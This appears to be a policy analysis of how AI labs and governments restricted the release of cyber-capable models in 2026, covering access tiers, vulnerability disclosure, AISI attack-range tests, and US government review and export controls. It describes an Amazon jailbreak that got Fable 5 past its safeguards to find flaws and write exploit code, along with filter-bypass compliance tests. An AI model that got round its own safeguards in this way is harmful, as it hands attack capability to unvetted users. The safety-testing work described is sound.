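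In May, OpenAI published an example of how its access levels differ. The default GPT‑5.5 declined to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a web development tool, and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT‑5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not use it against a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber also wrote a program to use the exploit against a live website, and tried it on the test server. OpenAI had trained this first version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5.

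A company that checks someone's identity still cannot know what that person will do later, or who might steal their password. Anthropic therefore keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations. At least every seven days, customers must also replace the digital keys that give programs access to the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) required individual members to use hardware security keys from 1 September. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* leaves part of the monitoring to participating organisations, which must track their employees' access and use.

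Once a model finds a flaw, somebody has to tell the software's maker without also telling attackers. Anthropic reported flaws to maintainers privately. For many that were still unpatched, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the lessons and fixes within 90 days, while its partners agreed to share information with one another only as far as they were able. OpenAI also reports flaws privately. It told Google about one in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and Google fixed it.

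The last decision is when to widen access. OpenAI tied wider access to better ways of verifying users and monitoring what they do, while Anthropic tied it to safeguards that could block dangerous uses of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes access as riskiest when users can give the model instructions directly. In August, Anthropic therefore also began running Mythos 5 inside security products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, so customers cannot ask the model for an exploit. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had let security vendors build its models into their products two months earlier.

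### One model in two versions

On 28 May, Anthropic announced "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release models as capable as Mythos within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

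These statements are easier to reconcile if a safeguard has to be both strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders through. Fable 5 gave up some precision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes guardrails that pass certain cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too. Vetted users got the same model, named Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that they are one underlying model and that their scores differ only on tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

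OpenAI limits cyber misuse with filters that screen requests and by training its models to refuse, and it can remove each protection separately. In August it tested both with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2% with the filters removed, as they are for users approved for Daybreak Blue, the lower access tier. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained further for this work and offers only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95%. This test measures how often a model complies more than how skilled it is. On another internal test, in which models had to find flaws and write them up, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did worse than the general model.

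OpenAI has become stricter as its models have improved. Under the current rules on its help page, Blue approval still reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, but only Red approval does so on GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol. Using GPT‑6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red.

Once the public can use a filtered version of a restricted model, the restriction also depends on how well the filters work. In April Anthropic kept the model from the public, so an attacker would have had to steal it or get into a partner's account. Since June the public has been able to use the same underlying model behind filters, and an attacker who words a request to get past them may get some of the restricted abilities without any vetting.

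### Coordination, imitation or a common cause in April

OpenAI's expansion came seven days after Glasswing began, but OpenAI was probably preparing its own product before then. On 9 April, two days after Anthropic launched Glasswing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. OpenAI could hardly have planned, trained and tested such a product in two days.

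OpenAI may still have known about Mythos before 7 April. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft of Anthropic's announcement had leaked earlier through a misconfigured publishing system, and that the draft warned of models whose attacks would far outpace defenders. The leak could have led OpenAI to move faster or influenced how it presented its product.

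The two labs' models reached similar abilities at nearly the same time, and this common cause explains more of the evidence. In April, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, but within a month OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 beat Mythos on a range of hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In June, an updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber scored 85.6% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

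There is little sign of an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. They chose different designs, and OpenAI seemed to criticise Anthropic's on the day it launched its own. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic had publicly invited other AI companies to help it set industry standards, but in April OpenAI announced its own programme. Under tacit coordination, OpenAI's restraint would have depended on Anthropic's, but OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 to the public, with safeguards, in late April while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos.

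Imitation is more plausible later in the year. By October, Anthropic had moved from a hand-picked group to tiers that anyone could apply for, much as OpenAI had in April. OpenAI, in turn, had made its lower tier less permissive for its newest models. Google began its pilot after watching both. The companies may have copied one another or learned the same lessons from running similar programmes.

### The open letter of 27 August

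In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other organisations jointly published an open letter warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* reports 116 signatories, and The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) lists Visa and Mastercard among them.

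OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* makes separate requests of four groups. It asks every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. It asks security companies to test defences continuously against frontier models and to help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools. It asks governments to fund defence where essential services cannot afford it, share threat intelligence and expand trusted access programmes faster.

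Frontier AI companies should provide "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support, especially to critical infrastructure defenders with few resources. They should also make AI agents traceable, so that somebody is accountable for what an agent does, and invest in authorised testing, private disclosure and verified fixes.

The letter does not bind its signatories. It sets no deadlines or sums of money and names no body to check compliance. Each lab can decide what access is "responsible", and the specific request to equip hospitals and water utilities is addressed to governments, so a lab could give hospitals no access to its best model without breaking a promise. This is weaker than the Irish Times summary, which described the letter as asking labs to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals. The letter also does not ask labs to delay or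 withhold any model. It is an explicit joint statement by competitors, but the costly commitments came from individual companies. Six days earlier, for example, Anthropic had announced a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, for securing open-source software.

### Who decides which defenders get access

Restricted release lets private companies influence who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in cybersecurity and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The labs also profit from restricted release because they can sell a model they consider too dangerous for general release, while both companies are considering stock market listings.

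The early choices partly support this objection. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while security firms outside the programme had to compete with them without it. Two weeks after the launch, CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, did not have access, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), though Anthropic said it had briefed the agency beforehand. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) also found that high prices and changing access rules made it almost impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently.

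OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and promised clear, objective criteria that it would increasingly apply automatically. Its current rules leave more room for judgment. One factor in granting access is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which no automatic check can measure. The rules do state that buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee access.

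Anthropic argues that its choices benefit others too, because when a vendor fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that never had the model. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for including a bank that mainly protects itself. Anthropic has also made access cheaper. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the best place for such work in the medium term. Anthropic's October rules still leave most decisions to the company, although the government takes part in reviews for the highest tier.

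How much the excluded organisations lose depends on what weaker models can do. Security experts told Axios in June that companies can defend themselves against AI-driven attacks without the most advanced models. Researchers at Aisle, a security firm, reported in April that widely available models could already find some of the flaws that Mythos had found. Aisle was not one of Glasswing's named partners, so it had an interest in that result. If it is right, smaller defenders are missing less than they fear, but attackers can use the same models. Aisle's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, told Axios that restricting a release therefore makes more sense if the worry is about the model writing new exploits rather than finding bugs.

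## How much a head start protects

Holding a model back from the public gives defenders time, but the time helps only if they complete five steps before attackers get similar tools. They have to find a flaw, verify it and report it to the software's maker. The maker has to write a patch, and then the people who run the software have to install it. Until they install it, their machines remain vulnerable, and a published patch can show attackers where to look.

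### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that defenders know of 10,000 flaws when a restricted model comes out and fix 200 a week, and that attackers get a comparable model after 26 weeks. By then the defenders have fixed 5,200, and 4,800 remain. If they fix 400 a week instead, they clear the list in 25 weeks. At 200 a week they would need a head start of 50 weeks, which a lab cannot guarantee because a rival may release a similar model sooner.

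Slow installation leaves more flaws open. If users take four weeks to install each patch, only patches released in the first 22 weeks of a 26-week head start are installed before it ends. That leaves 5,600 flaws open at 200 fixes a week, and 1,200 even at 400. The model also keeps finding new flaws while people fix the old ones. With 150 new flaws and 200 fixes a week, the list shrinks by only 50 a week, and 8,700 flaws are still open after 26 weeks even if users install every patch immediately.

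Every flaw counts equally in these totals, however dangerous it is. Defenders who fix the worst flaws first will be safer than the totals indicate, although an attacker may need only one of those left unfixed.

### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

Alongside the work of its Glasswing partners, Anthropic searches open-source software for flaws itself and publishes a running count. The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in the year to 2 November:

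| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six outside firms check the findings, and they had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this check, so some of those may be false alarms. Many confirmed flaws remain unreported because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report them. The number of reports fell between October and November because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

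By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures from the same dashboard quoted in a post on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a software security project. Over the next 23 weeks, maintainers patched 532 more flaws, or about 23 a week, while Anthropic reported about 149 more a week. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Even if Anthropic reported nothing new, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at 23 patches a week. To clear it in 26 weeks, they would have to patch seven or eight times as fast.

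Anthropic probably undercounts patches, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. But even if maintainers had fixed twice as many flaws as it counted, patching the rest would still take about 84 weeks. Maintainers do patch serious flaws faster. Anthropic estimated in May that they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or 14%, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

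An outside check at the end of the summer found problems with the numbers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison. If 421 is right, the patch rate has not risen since, averaging about 24 a week up to late August and 21 a week afterwards.

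The results from Glasswing's partners are larger and harder to check. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld details and asked readers to trust it. Anthropic withheld them because attackers could use the details of unpatched flaws. Researchers customarily wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing its details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's reason weakens with time, and the 90 days for those early findings ended in August.

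Partners who own their code can probably repair it much faster than volunteers can. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, about 30 times the rate of 23 a week for Anthropic's open-source reports. Large open-source projects can also move quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the maintainers of Linux patched more than a thousand flaws in October. The rate for Anthropic's open-source reports, many of which go to volunteers, therefore doesn't show how fast the whole industry repairs flaws.

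A patch also enters that count when a maintainer releases it, whether or not users have installed it. Anthropic does not track installations, so nobody can tell from these figures how many machines the programme has protected.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to attack a simulated network from start to finish. AppSec Adventures (2026) summarizes the April scores. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network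 that would take a person about 20 hours. Its average attempt completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT‑5.6 Sol | None |
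| December | Zero Energy | GPT‑6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT‑6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Last Ones was an easy target because it simulates a small, weakly defended network. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI's evidence at the time did not show that Mythos Preview could reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

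AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

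The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to intruders, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. An error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Still, a model released in November broke into a defended network on every attempt, while GPT‑5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. A head start against one generation of models may therefore do little against the next. The simulated machines had no patches from September or later, so the test cannot show whether fixes released in the autumn would have stopped the attack.

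### How long others took to catch up

OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within a month, far sooner than Anthropic had expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

The release of an unprotected model matters more to most attackers than the progress of a rival that has safeguards. Open-weight models are therefore a better measure of how long the head start lasts, because users can remove their safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) cites AISI reporting that these models trail the frontier by four to six months. Counting from 7 April, when Glasswing began, they would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early October. This estimate is based on a general lag, not on tests. If it is roughly right, the head start that Mythos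 Preview gave defenders had ended before November, when maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

With the same lag, open models would reach the level of GPT‑6.2 Astra between March and May 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability sometime in 2027.

Governments with their own models do not need to wait for a public release. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China either has such capabilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects the capability to spread and notes that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported progress with its own system for finding flaws.

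### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers then issued patches at record rates, but that as late as 22 September there was no sign of a comparable rise in attacks.

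On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining open models or illegally resold access with software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Developers originally made this software for authorised security testing. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such tool, Artex, which reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission in October.

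None of this shows that restricted release failed. It is meant to keep the strongest models away from attackers while defenders patch unknown flaws. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have fixed those weaknesses. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have followed if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. If open models did catch up between August and October, a rise in attacks from September would fit a head start that worked for a while and then ran out.

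The quiet summer is equally weak evidence that restriction worked, since attackers may have needed time to adopt new tools. An attack would be more informative if it used a restricted model or exploited a flaw that an access programme had reported but nobody had patched. Anthropic adds the details of each flaw to its ledger once the disclosure period ends, so investigators can look for such cases there.

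Illegal resale of access is a more direct threat to restricted release, because it gets around a lab's identity checks. The NCSC's warning does not establish that anyone resold access to a restricted cyber model, but the danger grows with the number of approved users. If each account independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking in six months, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 accounts, 63% with 200 and over 99% with 1,000. A lab can close a leaked account once it notices the misuse, so a leaked account does less lasting damage than the theft of the model.

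### Would wider release protect small organisations better?

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme had reached about 200 organisations by June. CSIS argues that AI will strengthen American defences only if it is deployed widely and safely, and wants Congress to fund help for small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities.

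Experience with GPT‑5.5 offers some support for wider release. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings cite it as a match for Mythos Preview. Almost five months after its public release, there was still no surge in attacks. But the public version had safeguards, so this supports releasing a model with safeguards, not giving everyone the version that vetted defenders use.

Attackers may also be able to use a new model sooner than defenders. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that automated defences are not yet mature enough for organisations to rely on. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may have to cancel appointments if an unsupervised agent makes a mistake while changing its systems. A small organisation with no security staff would find it especially hard to supervise an agent.

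Most small organisations also run software that other people wrote. A dental practice with the best model could find a flaw in its booking system but would still have to wait for the vendor to patch it. The practice would gain more from updating promptly, securing its logins and taking old systems off the internet, and the NCSC recommends much the same to everyone. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. Publicly available models can already help with some of this work.

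The argument for wider access is stronger for the vendors and maintainers that small organisations depend on, provided they also get help with repairs. If thousands more people could search open-source code with a model like Mythos Preview, they would add to the backlog of vulnerability reports that maintainers are already failing to clear. Money for maintainers, or a model that writes and tests patches for them to approve, would reduce that backlog.

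## Government review before release

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview itself. When it planned to add another 70 organisations some weeks later, the White House objected. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House was concerned about national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, and it is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then. No published procedure existed for settling such a disagreement.

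### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 5 May the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their existing agreements, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that the White House was still pressing Meta to join on 24 June. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) overlooked Meta when it concluded that every major US frontier lab now took part.

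In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Testers can then measure what a model can do and how easily someone can bypass its safeguards (jailbreaking). Anthropic also promised to have its staff work alongside the testers, to supply computing power for government research, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

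Outsiders see little of this work. White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump cancelled a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the draft order and feared it would threaten America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He signed a revised version on 2 June. LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the one significant change was shortening the review from 90 days to 30.

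The order's text on the White House website puts three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the cyber defence agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only an advisory role. The review has four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability, and the director of the NSA determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
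2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

The 30-day review period therefore comes before the first outside defenders get the model, as well as before public release. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, a full review could use up a sixth to a quarter of the defenders' head start.

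The order has no procedure for objecting to a model's release. Officials cannot use it to extend a review or forbid a release, and it gives developers no way to appeal. Section 3 also bars reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives developers no rights enforceable in court. An official who objects to a release can therefore ask the company to hold the model back, or look for authority under another law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that classified thresholds may let officials widen or narrow the review without public notice.

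### A finished but unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but the White House would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to the arrangement. They had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes. They could not scan or photograph the final text at the meeting, and Axios found in September that they were essentially working from memory.

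Public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several offices conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The models would be stored in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

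"Employees" would also have limited access during the review. Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review could slow development a little, because a lab could not make full use of the new model in its research for up to a month. None of the spring's restricted releases had that effect.

Open-weight models are exempt, although officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to them, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, but a voluntary scheme would not have reached those anyway, since it relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). American developers of open models worry that customers will come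 to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

In early September, companies still did not know who would review their models or how to start the process. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

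The clearest case of a review is OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September. Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it first. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Without the framework or a report from the reviewers, outsiders cannot check how thorough the review was or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it.

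### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an order after release

The government's strongest intervention came before the framework existed, and it concerned models that Anthropic had already released.

- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- **12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time:** Anthropic receives a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. It has no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it has cut off everyone.
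- **16 June:** Bloomberg publishes the letter.
- **23 June:** A company called Legion Legaltech challenges the directive in a federal court.
- **26 June:** Commerce frees Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter.
- **30 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifts the remaining controls after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
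- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide. Anthropic is still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed controls only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Sacks's account with Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor.

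Anthropic then repeated the tests on other models, and every one it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers with the report could check it. The government's evidence is harder to assess because the letter gave no details and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had by then offered only verbal evidence. If Anthropic's test results are right, removing one model gave little protection, because attackers could use others.

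The Commerce Department's legal basis was uncertain too. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that immediately requires a single company to get a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the directive applied to foreigners from all countries and identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

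Both provisions apply only if there is an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 online sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's parameters. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. Rozenshtein adds, in the government's favor, that some answers might contain information needed to build or use controlled items, and the rules do cover such information. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law went that far. The controls ended a week after Legion Legaltech sued.

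Before the controls ended, Anthropic made a technical fix and developed a closer relationship with officials. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The fix gives some support to Sacks' view that Anthropic could have solved the problem when officials asked. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to justify removing the original model.

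The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but another part of the government forced the model offline three days after release. Taking part in a review therefore does not assure a developer that it can keep selling the model.

### GPT‑5.6: a request before release

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT‑5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) broke the news on 25 June and called the request the first of its kind before a launch. The Information reported the same day that Altman had told staff about the limited rollout in a memo.

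OpenAI began the preview on 26 June, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary and as the best route to wider availability within weeks. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote on X, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI started the wider release on 9 July, shortly after officials dropped their objection.

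| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT‑5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | Export-control directive | Request from two White House offices |
| Stage | Three days after release | Before release |
| Known concern | A jailbreak found by Amazon | Unspecified security risks |
| Customers with access | None until 26 June | Government-approved partners |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |
| What preceded the end | New classifier, promises to government | Officials dropped their objection |

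The officials cited no law or particular test result, and OpenAI had rated the model below its own Critical level for cyber capability. The officials were still building the framework when they made the request, so part of the delay may have come from the lack of a procedure rather than from anything they found in the model. The order of 2 June envisaged developers and the government choosing early users together, but here the government approved the list, which gave it more influence than joint selection would have.

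### How voluntary is the review?

No law requires a company to submit a model for review. But OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the directive against Anthropic, which had already lost government business over its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Sacks, Anthropic was an example of what happens to a company that refuses. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the review could become a "soft mandate". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

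A review can be worthwhile even for a company that sees no safety benefit in it. Suppose a review delays a launch by ten days, while a recall lasts 18 days and costs three times as much per day as the delay because customers have already built the model into their work. The recall then costs as much as 54 days of delay. A company that cares only about these costs should accept the review if it lowers the chance of a recall by more than 10/54, or about 19 percentage points. Anthropic's experience suggests the actual reduction might be smaller. Losing a government contract would add to the cost of refusing a review.

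However, participation alone is not evidence of pressure. Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing for almost two years before the directive, and OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI before the order. Meta had not joined by late June, and officials were asking it to sign rather than ordering its models off the market. But Meta had no model known to match Mythos, so officials had less reason to compel it. A better test would be whether a lab could release a strong cyber model over the government's objection without consequences.

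### Proposals for binding rules

Both labs proposed legislation in June. Days before the directive, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or deter a model's release if outside testing found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When Anthropic lost Fable 5, it again accepted that the government should be able to block releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

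OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that only the federal government combines classified intelligence with the expertise and secure computers needed to test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), apparently a commentary on this blueprint, identifies mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI as the blueprint's central measure. However, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

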